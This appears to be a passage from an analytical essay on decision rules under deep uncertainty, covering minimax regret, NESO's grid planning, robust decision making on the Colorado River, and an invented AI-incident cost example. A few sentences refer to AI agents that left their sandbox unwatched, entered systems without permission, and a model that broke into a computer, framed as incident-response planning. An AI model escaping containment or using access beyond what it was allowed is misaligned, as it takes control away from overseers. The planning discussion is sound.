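Somebody could also exploit this deliberately. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the cheapest in at least one future, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a decoy. The decoy has to be extremely cheap in that future, so that every existing option has a large regret there but the favoured option has the smallest. It also has to be so expensive in the other futures that nobody chooses the decoy itself.

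A planner who chooses among projects from competing firms should worry about this. In another of their examples, a planner following the rule chooses among three projects, X, Y and Z, and builds only Y. If Z's owner withdraws it, the planner builds both X and Y. The firm behind X loses its contract because of a rival project that is not built in either case, even though the projects' costs are independent of each other.

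An option can affect the result only if it is the cheapest in at least one future, so a planner can guard against decoys by checking whether the cost that makes an option cheapest is believable. Anderson and Zachary also suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which makes it harder to manipulate the result with a single extreme cost. But they show that no ordinary rule based on regret can avoid the problem entirely unless it amounts to minimising the expected cost under some set of probabilities, and minimax regret was meant to avoid using probabilities.

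### How extreme scenarios decide the result

The list of futures matters as much as the list of options. Before each capacity auction, in which the government pays companies to have generating capacity available in a future winter, the system operator recommends how much to buy. Its 2015 report, for the winter of 2019–20, used five main scenarios and 14 variations on them, such as a colder winter. In each scenario, the cost of a given amount of capacity was

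£17,000 × expected shortfall in megawatt-hours + £49,000 × capacity in megawatts

Planners value each megawatt-hour of electricity that people want but cannot get at £17,000. The least worst regret answer was 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that only two of the 19 scenarios, the most extreme at either end, determined that figure. The analysts could have altered or deleted the other 17 without changing it, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

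This happens because the planner balances the largest regret from buying too much against the largest regret from buying too little. Suppose, to simplify, that each gigawatt too many wastes £49 million and each gigawatt too few causes net harm of £98 million. If the best amount is 45 gigawatts in the lowest scenario and 51 in the highest, the rule gives 49 gigawatts, at which the regret is £196 million in either scenario. If an analyst then adds a scenario in which the country needs 54 gigawatts, the answer rises to 51 and the country spends another £98 million on capacity, however improbable the new scenario is.

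Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this result. When a planner is setting one quantity, two scenarios are enough to determine the answer, provided the regrets are well behaved. With two quantities, at most three scenarios are needed, and each additional quantity raises the maximum by one. They conclude that planners often replace an arbitrary set of probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

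The limit on the number of scenarios does not apply when the planner chooses whole projects, as in network planning, but the result can be even less stable. In one example with three projects and five scenarios, the rule leads to building nothing. Removing any one scenario leads to building at least one project, and the set of projects is different for each scenario removed.

In *Decision making for future energy systems*, a 2020 report for the energy regulator Ofgem, Dent, French and Zachary wrote that they were "very uncomfortable" with treating minimax regret as objective. They pointed out that analysts far removed from the decision may choose the extreme scenarios, and may include one simply to fill out the range. They recommended that planners use a core set of plausible scenarios to find good options, and use the extreme ones only to test those options.

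This doesn't show that Britain bought the wrong amount of capacity. Anderson and Zachary presented their analysis to the system operator, which tested its 2017 recommendation much more thoroughly as a result, and the recommendation held up. But in 2021 the government's panel of technical experts was still worried about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. The problem could be worse for an AI incident, because people agree much less about which futures are plausible enough to include, and adding human extinction to the list would probably determine the result.

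### Manski's defence

The economist Charles Manski, who studies how to choose policies when the evidence is inconclusive, defends minimax regret in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). He argues that an option's largest regret measures how much harm a decision maker's ignorance can do. If that regret is small, the option is close to the best available whatever the truth turns out to be. Delaying both network upgrades is attractive for that reason.

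The statistician Herman Chernoff first raised the objection about irrelevant options in 1954. Manski accepts that the rule can violate the principle but denies that this is a good reason to reject the rule. When the rule selects a single option, that option is never dominated, meaning no other option does at least as well in every future and better in some. So a planner who picks B from the short list, or A from the longer one, has not overlooked a plainly better choice.

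This is a good reply when someone has one decision to make and a fixed list of options. It is weaker when a regulator's list comes partly from companies with a stake in the result, because adding a decoy can change which option is chosen even if the chosen option isn't dominated. Avoiding dominated options is also a low standard, since all three options in the example meet it, including C.

Manski illustrates the rule with an imaginary fatal disease. One of two treatments always works and the other never does, but nobody knows which is which, and no patient can have both. If doctors give everyone the same treatment, everyone could die when all could have been saved. Giving each treatment to half the patients guarantees that half survive, which halves the largest possible regret. A planner who instead minimised expected deaths would give everyone whichever treatment seemed even slightly more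 likely to work.

Splitting the patients also reveals which treatment works, so doctors can save everyone who falls ill later. An AI company that is unsure about a new safeguard could try it on half its users. The reasoning is less convincing for releasing a dangerous model, because halving the number of users may not halve the risk if a single user could cause a disaster.

Minimax regret also does not always produce a single answer. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) examines decisions about whether to adopt a treatment when even perfect data would leave its effect uncertain. If that uncertainty is large enough compared with the random error in the data, infinitely many rules for turning the data into a decision minimize worst-case regret. Some of these rules differ greatly, so the decision maker needs another reason to choose between them.

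### Robust Bayesian analysis

By 2024, NESO had its own doubts about least worst regret. The government wanted it to plan much of the network around a single pathway for the energy system instead of several scenarios, and to build some lines before demand for them was certain. According to NESO's *CSNP Decision Making Tool*, a cautious rule designed for several scenarios might not suit that task. NESO spent £90,000 on a three-month study of alternatives for its future Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP).

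In *CSNP*, the consultants Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) collected 51 requirements from NESO staff and reviewed methods used in other industries. They rejected some methods outright and set others aside, including robust decision making, which they thought could be complex and hard to communicate. Four remained: least worst regret, info-gap analysis, robust Bayesian analysis and stochastic optimisation. Stochastic optimisation is a family of techniques that search for the best decision in a model with random elements.

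They scored each of the four methods from 1 to 5 on 16 criteria and weighted the scores. Explainability counted for 19% of the total, by far the most, while the ability to manage uncertainty counted for 9%, the same as support and training. Robust Bayesian analysis came first and least worst regret second.

Robust Bayesian analysis starts from the ordinary expected cost of each option,

expected cost of option i = sum over all futures j of p(j) × c(i, j)

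where p(j) is the probability of future j. The analyst then repeats the calculation across all the probabilities that someone might reasonably hold, and looks for an option that is always the cheapest or close to it. Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), in *CSNP*, a companion note from the University of Edinburgh, recommend varying the costs and the list of scenarios as well.

In the example with options A, B and C, B has the lowest expected cost if the probability of future 1 is below 59%, A if it is between 59% and 80%, and C if it is above 80%. Removing C does not change the 59% threshold between B and A. People whose estimates all lie between 60% and 75% can therefore agree on A.

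Planners can examine NESO's two upgrades in the same way. Delaying both has the lowest expected cost if the first scenario is more than about 16% likely, however the remaining probability is split between the other two. Anyone who thinks the first scenario is that likely can support the delay without accepting minimax regret as a decision rule.

### The study's test on network data

Palmer and colleagues tried both methods on data from an earlier network assessment, with four scenarios and five possible upgrades, A to E, which could be combined in 32 ways. The least worst regret choice was to build all five, with a largest regret of £1.5 million. When they tried a wide range of probabilities for the scenarios, building all five had the lowest expected cost in 99.4% of cases. In the rest, building only A, B and C had a lower expected cost, by less than £50,000.

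Since the two methods agreed, the researchers showed the advantages of the Bayesian method by adding £10 million, or 0.04%, to the cost of building all five upgrades in one scenario. With this change, the least worst regret choice was to drop upgrade D. In the Bayesian analysis, dropping D was best in 57% of cases and building everything was best in about 43%. Dropping D was best in 84% of cases if the altered scenario had a probability of at least 40%.

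The Bayesian result is more informative because it shows that the choice is close and identifies the belief that would decide it. But Palmer and colleagues acknowledge that the small change affected both methods. The choice also hardly mattered in this example. Where dropping D was wrong, it cost at most £5 million more than the best alternative, out of a total of roughly £25 billion.

Each percentage is the share of the tested probability combinations in which an option came out best. Palmer and colleagues call this "confidence" and suggest that NESO could tell the public that it has, for instance, 90% confidence that an option is the best. The percentages are easy to misread because, if the combinations give too much weight to an implausible scenario, the wrong option can come out best in 90% of them. Deciding which combinations to test requires judgement, just as choosing scenarios does.

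The methods' scores are also weak evidence. The weights drew on a survey that only seven people completed, and some of the criteria, such as licensing and data security, are better suited to buying software than to choosing a decision rule. The University of Edinburgh's independent review reached the same recommendation, but one of the reviewers was Stan Zachary, who had been criticising least worst regret in print for years. The mathematical objections are a better reason to accept the recommendation than the scores.

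The study's formula for regret is correct, but the accompanying text also contains a mistake. It subtracts an option's lowest cost across all the scenarios, when it should subtract the lowest cost of any option in the same scenario. In the first example, the incorrect version would give A a largest regret of 5 and B a largest regret of 12, so the planner would choose A instead of B. The Edinburgh note defines regret correctly.

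Dent, Wilson and Zachary recommend explicit probabilities because they think the grid's possible futures are well enough understood and the available decisions are clearly defined. They accept that other methods may be needed where neither is true. An AI incident may be such a case, at least in its first days.

### What NESO has adopted since

NESO has not committed to the recommended method. In its *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (June 2025), NESO promised only to explore the method's potential. The March 2025 method for NESO's transitional network plan kept least worst regret, along with a variant that weights each scenario.

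NESO justified the weights by saying, wrongly, that the ordinary rule assumes every scenario is equally likely. In the example with three options, equal probabilities would make B the cheapest on average, at 6 compared with 7.5 for A and 15 for C, but least worst regret leads to A. The Edinburgh researchers found no way to interpret the weights as probabilities and no scientific basis for the weighted rule.

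Under NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (April 2026), planners will instead compare electricity network designs by cost-benefit analysis, using the one energy pathway that the government has chosen. They may then vary the construction costs, weather or delivery dates, and test the design against other pathways if the plan's governing committees think it appropriate. Ofgem's *Approval of NESO's CSNP Methodology* accepts the method on condition that NESO supplies more detail in some areas. New Power's *New generation cost data delays NESO spatial plans* reports that the first full plan is due by the end of 2028.

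Planning around one pathway avoids the argument over extreme scenarios but sets aside most of the uncertainty. The chosen pathway is in effect treated as certain in the main calculation. This is partly reasonable, because the government can help bring about the future it has chosen. But a network built for that future could be a poor investment if the policy fails, and the tests that would reveal this are optional.

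The new method can also let an irrelevant option affect the result. Before the final analysis, NESO will rank the designs on their environmental effects, their effects on communities, and how easy they are to build and to operate. It will keep only the designs near the top of every ranking, such as the first five. A new design that does very well on one criterion and badly on the others could push a good design from fifth place to sixth on that criterion, and both would then be eliminated. NESO can relax the cut-off, but this would help only if somebody noticed the problem.

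NESO still uses least worst regret for the capacity auctions. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025), which reviews NESO's recommendations for the government, reported that NESO had departed from precedent by adding a risk premium to the result. The panel supported this "ad hoc" adjustment and supported it again a year later (Panel of Technical Experts, 2026). A planner who adds a premium presumably thinks the rule's answer is not cautious enough, which is a judgement about how likely and how harmful a shortage would be.

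## Robust decision making on the Colorado River

Unlike minimax regret, robust decision making (RDM), which NESO's consultants set aside, helps analysts improve the options on a list as well as choose between them. The US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the big dams on the Colorado River, used RDM in a 2012 study of the river's next 50 years. The study correctly identified the kind of drought that would cause trouble. Fourteen years later, the river's two largest reservoirs were at record lows and some of the states that share the river had gone to court.

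### How the method works

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe RDM as running the usual analysis backwards. Planners normally forecast the future and then choose the best plan for it. In RDM, they start with a plan and ask which futures would make it fail:

1. Officials and other people with a stake in the decision agree on their goals, their options and the uncertainties that matter.
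2. Analysts simulate each plan hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the few conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds. This step is called scenario discovery.
4. They compare what the options cost and where each one fails, revise the plan, often by adding triggers, and test it again.

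Scenario discovery has to balance catching every failure against avoiding false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan fails in 100 of 1,000 futures. Rainfall drops by a tenth in 200 futures, and the plan fails in 80 of those. A rule that predicts failure whenever rainfall drops by a tenth therefore catches 80% of the failures, but only 40% of the futures it picks out are failures. Adding a second condition might narrow the 200 futures to 90, of which 70 are failures. The longer rule catches only 70% of the failures, but 78% of the futures it picks out are failures.

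RAND used the method in 2007 to test a water plan for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California. The analysts ran the plan through 200 futures and counted it as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only when they occurred together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount soaking into the ground fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

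The analysts then added a trigger. Every five years, the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a set threshold. With the same early investments, the number of failures fell to about 30. When the agency also expanded water recycling and the storage of surplus water, the number fell to 25. Most of the improvement came from the trigger, but the simulated agency never failed to notice the gap or act on it.

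### The 2012 study

A 1922 agreement gave 7.5 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year to four upstream states (the Upper Basin) and the same amount to Arizona, California and Nevada (the Lower Basin). An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre of land one foot deep. A later treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet a year, but the river often carries less than the combined 16.5 million.

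The Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states began their study in January 2010. RAND joined two years later, according to a summary reprinted in Coyote Gulch's *Rand, Justice, Infrastructure, and Environment* (2013). The team combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six water demand scenarios and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate after 2026. This produced 23,508 futures, which the Bureau's *System Reliability Analysis and Evaluation of Options and Strategies* (2012) breaks down by the source of the flows.

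| Source of the river flows | Flow sequences | Futures | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements from about the past 100 years | 103 | 1,236 | 5.3% |
| Flows reconstructed for nearly 1,250 years | 1,244 | 14,928 | 63.5% |
| A blend of the two | 500 | 6,000 | 25.5% |
| Climate-model projections | 112 | 1,344 | 5.7% |

For each future, a computer model simulated 12 reservoirs and more than 400 water users, month by month, until 2060. The team tracked about 100 measures of performance, including hydropower, boating and wildlife. Two were central to the water supply. The Upper Basin failed if less than 75 million acre-feet flowed past Lee Ferry, the dividing point between the basins, in any ten-year period. The Lower Basin failed if Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, fell below 1,000 feet above sea level.

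Scenario discovery reduced the thousands of simulations to a pair of flow thresholds for each basin. Under the existing management, the Lower Basin was vulnerable if the river's natural flow (what it would carry without dams or withdrawals) averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. The corresponding thresholds for the Upper Basin were 14 million and 11 million. The conditions that threatened the Lower Basin had already occurred, so people could take them seriously without accepting any climate forecast.

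The public and the participating organisations suggested more than 150 ways to save water or find more of it. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) compares four portfolios built from these ideas.

| Portfolio | Contents | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everything in B or C | Most water, up to about 6.3 million acre-feet a year, at the highest cost |
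| B | Proven and reliable sources, including desalinated seawater and water piped from the Missouri River | At least as good as any other at protecting Lake Mead |
| C | Options with low energy use and little environmental harm, plus a bank of saved water for the Upper Basin | Better than B for the Upper Basin, worse for Lake Mead |
| D | Only what B and C have in common | Least water, about 4 million acre-feet a year, at the lowest cost |

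The team first simulated building every option in A as soon as possible. By some measures, the share of years with a failure fell from over 50% to as low as 5%. The team then simulated portfolios in which most options waited for a trigger. For example, the trigger for protecting Lake Mead combined a lake level of 1,040 feet with a five-year average flow of 13.35 million acre-feet, and gave about three years' warning before the lake fell below 1,000 feet. Waiting for triggers reduced the yearly cost in 2060 by more than 25%. The portfolios would still cost roughly $2 billion to $5 billion a year by then, and perhaps $7 billion under the climate-model projections.

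The Bureau did not recommend a portfolio. It sorted the options by how often the simulations used them and how soon.

| When the simulations used the option | Options |
|---|---|
| Early, across all futures | Saving water in cities and industry; in some portfolios also on farms and at power plants |
| Early, if flows were below 15 and 13 million acre-feet | Saving water on farms, recycling city wastewater, desalinating farm runoff at the Salton Sea |
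| Early, if flows were below 14 and 11 million | Desalinating groundwater near Yuma, piping water from the Missouri |
| Later, even with low flows | Desalinating seawater, reusing household grey water, controlling dust |

RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) lists water conservation in cities and on farms, along with groundwater desalination, as consistently effective, and seawater desalination as an option for harsher futures. An official who accepted this analysis could have started the conservation work immediately, without settling the argument about climate change.

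### What happened to the river

The river's average flow has since fallen below the 11 million acre-feet that marked a drought in the most severe of the study's categories. *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (Colorado River Research Group, 2026), a collection by independent scholars, puts the average natural flow over the past seven years at 10.3 million acre-feet, 32% below the 20th-century average. In *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water*, Gardner (2026) attributes the shrinking river to reduced snowpack, greater evaporation, and promises of more water than the river carries.

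One set of triggers did work, but the cuts it set off were too small for the river's decline. Under guidelines that the federal government adopted in 2007, a forecast that Lake Mead would fall below 1,075 feet led to cuts in water deliveries to Arizona and Nevada. The government first made such a forecast in August 2021, and the cuts began the next year without a new negotiation. The states had already accepted further cuts in drought plans in 2019, and in 2023 the Lower Basin states agreed to save another 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, when the guidelines and the drought plans were due to expire.

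The Bureau of Reclamation began work on replacement rules in June 2023. By then it had more than a decade of experience with methods for planning under deep uncertainty, as *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes, and its planners could consult RAND's guide to them, *Water Planning For the Uncertain Future*. The Bureau also put a tool online that let states, tribes and other groups design reservoir rules and test them against many possible flows. Its *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* reports that participants spent two and a half years developing alternatives, six of which the Bureau evaluated, but did not reach a consensus.

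The Bureau warned in June 2026 that it would impose a plan if the states remained deadlocked. The river was then having its worst water year on record, according to *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (Myskow, 2026). On August 21, the Interior Department (2026) issued the final decision and announced that the combined contents of Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream, were at their lowest since before Lake Powell began filling in 1963. Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028, about 27% of its supply and 48% more than it was already giving up, according to *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (ABC15, 2026). *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts* (Bolster, 2026) explains that the plan makes cuts compulsory for the Lower Basin but voluntary for the Upper Basin. Nevada has since gone to court, and Arizona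 has joined the case.

The decision resembles an adaptive plan in one respect. It sets a broad range of permitted operations for ten years but specifies the details for only two, so officials can revise them as the river changes. That flexibility may have come more from the deadlock than from RDM.

### Did the analysis improve the outcome?

There is good evidence that RDM improved the analysis. A study based on a single forecast could not have shown which combination of long-term decline and drought would cause the system to fail, or how much triggers could reduce costs. The Bureau also kept using such methods, so its planners presumably found them at least somewhat useful.

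RAND also applied robust decision making to terrorism insurance. In 2007, Congress was deciding whether to renew a law under which the government shares insurers' losses from very large attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of simulations and found that this assumption was one of the two that mattered most. The law saved money at almost any other level of compensation. Lempert and colleagues credit the analysis with contributing significantly to the debate, and Congress did renew the law. But they helped to develop the method, and Congress might have renewed the law anyway.

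The evidence that RDM improves outcomes is much weaker. Nobody knows how low the reservoirs would be without the 2012 study, since some of the conservation it favoured might not have happened. Record lows don't show that the method failed, either. The study found that its portfolios would make little difference before 2027, because few of the options could be ready by then.

The portfolios also left out changes to how the reservoirs operate, the subject that later divided the states. They consisted only of ways to save water or find more. An analysis can test only the options that people are willing to list, and a list that every state can accept will probably omit options that make a particular state worse off.

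The 2012 results gave the states a strong reason to work out early how they would share a much smaller river. Talks would have required little, and the states would have given up nothing under an agreement for very dry years if those years never came. The states underreacted by leaving the question largely open until the old rules were about to expire, and that would have been true even if the rain had returned.

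### Hidden probabilities

RDM analysts have to choose which futures to simulate, and any count of failures depends on that choice, even though analysts often say they don't need to know how likely each future is. In the Colorado study, fewer than 6% of the futures came from climate models, mainly because the team had far more reconstructed flows to draw on.

In an invented example, a plan fails in 60% of the climate-model futures and 10% of the others, which works out to 13% of all the futures. If the team had given the four sources of flow equal weight, the figure would have been 22.5%. Neither number is the probability of failure, and the Bureau of Reclamation warned readers not to treat its results as "probabilistic estimates of what could happen". Readers who see that a plan succeeds in 87% of futures will still find it hard not to treat that figure as its chance of success.

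Scenario discovery provides a partial answer. A finding such as "the plan fails if flows drop below 15 and 13 million acre-feet" depends much less on the mix of futures than a percentage does, as long as the mix includes enough dry ones. People can then argue about how likely that one condition is. Researchers at RAND later did this for the Colorado and estimated that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30% or more, the options in the 2012 study would probably not be enough, and the region would need more drastic measures such as water pricing and markets. The analysis still ends with a judgement about probability, as the break-even analysis for the swine flu vaccine did, but it is a single judgement that everyone can see.

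### Time and authority

The Colorado study took almost three years, even though the Bureau already had a detailed model of the river. Nobody has a comparable model of how a new AI ability leads to harm, and a regulator could not build one in the days after an incident. A simpler analysis could use expert estimates instead of a simulation, which would be quicker but easier for an interested party to influence.

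Learning from new evidence can be slow too. The RAND researchers who studied severe decline also simulated a planner who used Bayesian updating. The planner began in 2012 with a 25% probability of severe decline, 50% for a milder decline and 25% for everything else. In a future with severe decline, the planner had ruled out "everything else" by 2040 but was still unsure how bad the decline was. Evidence about AI usually arrives faster than evidence about a river's average flow, but a trigger that requires near certainty could still lead to action too late.

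The triggers in the 2012 study were also limited because they set off measures inside a computer model. A desalination plant could start on time there because the model assumed that someone had already planned and built it. The Bureau of Reclamation acknowledged that its triggers did not signal when to begin feasibility studies, permits or construction. If a project takes ten years to build, a trigger that gives three years' warning comes too late to have it ready when it is needed.

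Those triggers also didn't oblige anyone to act. The 2007 guidelines were binding because the government had adopted them and had the authority to enforce them. Robust decision making can help people choose a sensible trigger, but it can't make a state give up water or a company stop a test.

Lempert makes a broader case for the method in his 2025 essay on the Great Acceleration. He expects the rapid growth of human activity to transform society in some way, and he is sure that both experts and decision makers will be surprised as it happens. He recommends using several models, learning continuously and letting the people affected help design the solutions, and believes this can repair communication between experts, officials and the public. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) adds that people should manage uncertainty through their choice of action instead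 of relying on science to remove it.

The argument about surprise is persuasive, and it applies to AI at least as well as to water. The claim about repairing conversations fits the Colorado less well, since the states shared the same models for years and still ended up in court. RDM works best when people disagree about the future, but the states mainly disagreed about who should have less water, which more simulations would not have settled.

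### What can be prepared before an incident

Much of the slow work in RDM does not depend on the details of an incident, so an AI company or regulator could do it in advance. It could agree on its goals, list its possible responses and test each one against past and invented incidents. A company that tested the response "keep the experiment running while staff investigate" would soon find that it fails when agents have already left their sandbox and nobody is reading their reasoning, the situation OpenAI's staff faced on June 27. The company could then add a trigger for pausing the experiment, such as an agent moving from a sandbox into the internal network, and name the person who must order the pause.

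The warning time matters as much as the trigger. If a company needs two months to build a new classifier, a trigger that fires on the day of release is too late. The work has to start earlier, as it did for Claude Opus 4. The plan should also state what evidence would end a measure. Neither the swine flu programme nor the June order against Anthropic did this.

Nobody can prepare for every explanation, as Hugging Face's investigators found, so triggers based on observed events are safer than triggers based on a diagnosis. Staff can apply the rule "pause if an agent enters a system it has no permission to use" even if nobody yet knows why the agent did it. If the rule is "pause if there has been a capability jump", they first have to establish whether there was one, which may take weeks.

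## The four methods applied to the same problem

The swine flu programme, the moth, the British grid and the Colorado River were different problems, so they can't show whether the four methods would have led to different decisions on any one of them. A few researchers have applied several methods to a single problem, such as a polluted lake, climate policy or a regional water supply. Doing the same for a simplified AI incident takes only arithmetic, but the costs have to be invented.

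### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared five ways of deciding how much pollution a village should let into its lake. The development that causes the pollution benefits the villagers, but above an unknown level of phosphorus the lake suddenly turns cloudy, possibly permanently. Two of the methods were choosing the plan with the highest expected benefit and following the precautionary principle, and the other three were versions of robust decision making.

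ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise, rebuilds the model in code. Each year the lake keeps a fifth of its phosphorus and gains about 0.1 units from natural sources, plus whatever the villagers add. Once the lake is cloudy, recycling within it adds another 0.25 units a year. Each unit of pollution adds 1 to the villagers' net benefit, and each cloudy year subtracts 10. They can learn where the threshold is by watching the lake, but their measurements become accurate only as the phosphorus gets close to it.

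The best evidence puts the threshold at about 0.8, but the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. If the villagers trust the evidence completely, their best plan starts with 0.31 units of pollution a year. That works well if the threshold is 0.9. If it is 0.3, the first year's pollution takes the lake to about 0.44 and turns it cloudy. Stopping all pollution would then barely help, because natural inflow and recycling would keep the level near 0.44.

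The exercise compares the trusting plan with a very cautious plan that starts at 0.01 units. The exercise's figures are approximate because its author read the cautious plan's settings off a graph and could not reproduce the original results exactly. The trusting plan has a regret of 293 if the threshold is 0.3, while the cautious plan has a regret of 8 if the threshold is 0.9. If those were the only two possible thresholds, the villagers should choose the trusting plan only if they were more than 97% sure of the higher one. If they would accept a regret of up to 12, the cautious plan is acceptable whatever the threshold is, but the trusting plan is unacceptable if the threshold is below 0.6.

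Caution was bound to do well in a model where the damage is permanent and the loss from a cloudy year is ten times the benefit from a unit of pollution. The more useful finding is that the three robust approaches pointed to similar strategies. One approach gives up some expected benefit to depend less on assumptions, another looks for acceptable results across many futures, and the third keeps options open. Lempert and Collins concluded that such strategies may be better than the optimum when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different options. The number of options matters because villagers who can choose only between trust and extreme caution can't gain much from any method.

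### Climate policy and English water supply

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) uses RDM and info-gap analysis to examine how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions. In its model, a major Atlantic current could collapse if carbon dioxide passes an unknown level. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, which discusses a 2011 draft of the paper, reports that the researchers tested four strategies in 2,662 futures.

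Info-gap analysis and RDM led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". Hall and colleagues note that the methods differ in the order of their steps, their treatment of gains and losses, and their use of imprecise probabilities. Info-gap analysis works outwards from a best estimate, for example, whereas RDM examines the whole set of futures. *Sustainable decision making in climate change adaptation* adds that methods usually measure robustness in different ways, so nobody can simply check which one found the more robust policy.

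Sniedovich asked why anyone would search outwards from an estimate when four strategies in 2,662 futures produce only 10,648 results, which a computer can check in full. His criticism is fair for this study, but less so for problems with too many futures to list. He also could not check the results, because the draft did not include the function that produced them.

Roach, Kapelan and colleagues emphasise the disagreement more in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*. They report that the two methods led to different "best" solutions in the climate study and in a 2013 water-planning comparison by Matrosov and colleagues. Their own test, on a water supply zone in Sussex, compared info-gap analysis with robust optimisation, which differs from RDM but also considers the whole set of futures. They used each method to find the cheapest plans that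 would keep the risk of a water shortage acceptable in a given share of futures. Info-gap analysis produced more expensive plans across the full range of targets.

The likely reason is how the method searches. Roach and colleagues started from a mid-range future and moved to neighbouring ones only as long as the plan kept succeeding. A plan therefore got no credit for succeeding in a future if failures in between stopped the search from reaching it, so the water company had to spend more to reach the same score. The extra spending is worthwhile only if futures near the starting point are more likely than distant ones, which is a judgement about probability.

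### Is it sound to look for "good enough in most futures"?

RDM's developers often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine in *Tough enough?* whether this is rational. They could find no track record to support it, because the methods were new and the decisions they informed would take decades to play out. Plenty of evidence shows that traditional forecasting fails under deep uncertainty, but it doesn't favour RDM over any other alternative, so any case for robust satisficing has to rest on argument.

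As with the Colorado study, counting each future once amounts to treating them all as equally likely. Defenders of RDM could reply to this objection if they counted probability estimates instead of futures. They could argue that if the evidence supports no single estimate, none of them is the true one, so the share of estimates that favour a plan is not a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that this helps much. RDM researchers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which implies that true ones exist. Most RDM studies also count futures, and exactly one of those will happen.

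They are more sympathetic to looking for acceptable options instead of the best one, and they explain why with an analogy to voting. Suppose that 60% of voters prefer a climate policy combining a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If everyone votes for their favourite, the combined policy wins. But if there are two versions of it with slightly different subsidies, its supporters may split 30 to 30, and the tax alone wins. This can't happen if people vote for every policy they find acceptable. If we treat each probability estimate as a voter, a rule that looks for acceptable options avoids vote splitting in the same way.

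The protection works only if "acceptable" has a fixed meaning. RDM studies usually define it by regret, so adding an option can change which of the others are acceptable, as it can with minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed limit, especially for catastrophes. If nobody could have prevented a disaster, every option would have zero regret, even though the outcome was disastrous. They admit that some other voting method, with no limit, might be better still.

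Someone then has to set the limit, and the choice can depend entirely on that limit. A university lecture, *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, gives an example with three options and three futures, where higher numbers are better.

| Option | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | −6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | −2 | 3 | 8 |

If the minimum acceptable value is 1, B is acceptable in all three futures and wins. If the minimum is 3, B and C tie, and if it is 4, all three options tie. If it is 5, B is unacceptable in every future, even though it has the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret.

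### An AI incident with invented costs

In the invented example of a model that broke into a computer, a report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised the regulator's probability of a capability jump from 5% to 17%. Suppose the regulator can now respond in three ways. The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units, and p is the probability of a jump.

| Response | Cost if no jump | Cost if jump | Expected cost | Expected cost at 17% |
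|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 100p | 17.4 |
| Targeted restriction, such as limiting help with hacking to vetted customers | 8 | 30 | 8 + 22p | 11.8 |
| Full suspension | 40 | 10 | 40 − 30p | 34.8 |

The last column uses the unrounded probability, 17.4%. Waiting has the lowest expected cost if p is below 0.10, the targeted restriction if p is between 0.10 and 0.62, and full suspension if p is above 0.62.

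The middle range is so wide that experts who estimate 15% and 60% should support the same measure, while experts who estimate 5% and 15% should support different ones even though their estimates are much closer. The details of the report raised the regulator's estimate from 5% to 17%, which crosses the lower threshold and is enough to justify a restriction. Any likelihood ratio above about 2.2 would also have justified one, so a regulator who treated a ratio of 4 as 3.1, the underreaction that Augenblick and colleagues measured, would still have made the right choice.

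### Testing before acting

The regulator could also ask whether weaker models can do the same thing, as Anthropic did after the June order. Suppose they reproduce the result 10% of the time if there was a jump and 90% of the time if there wasn't.

| Test result | Chance of this result | Probability of a jump afterwards | Cheapest response | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models succeed | 76% | 2% | Wait | 2.3 |
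| Weaker models fail | 24% | 65% | Full suspension | 20.4 |

The expected loss is 6.6 if the regulator tests before acting and 11.8 if it acts without testing. The difference, 5.2 units, is the value of information, provided that the test is free and instant. A perfect test would be worth about 10. The targeted restriction is the best response before the test because it is a compromise between two possibilities. After either result, another response is better because the test largely distinguishes the two possibilities.

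Testing takes time, and the delay could make a later suspension less effective if there was a jump. With these numbers, the regulator should still test first unless the delay would add more than about 33 units of harm in that case. A week's delay might add that much if attackers already had the model, but probably not if the model had never left the company.

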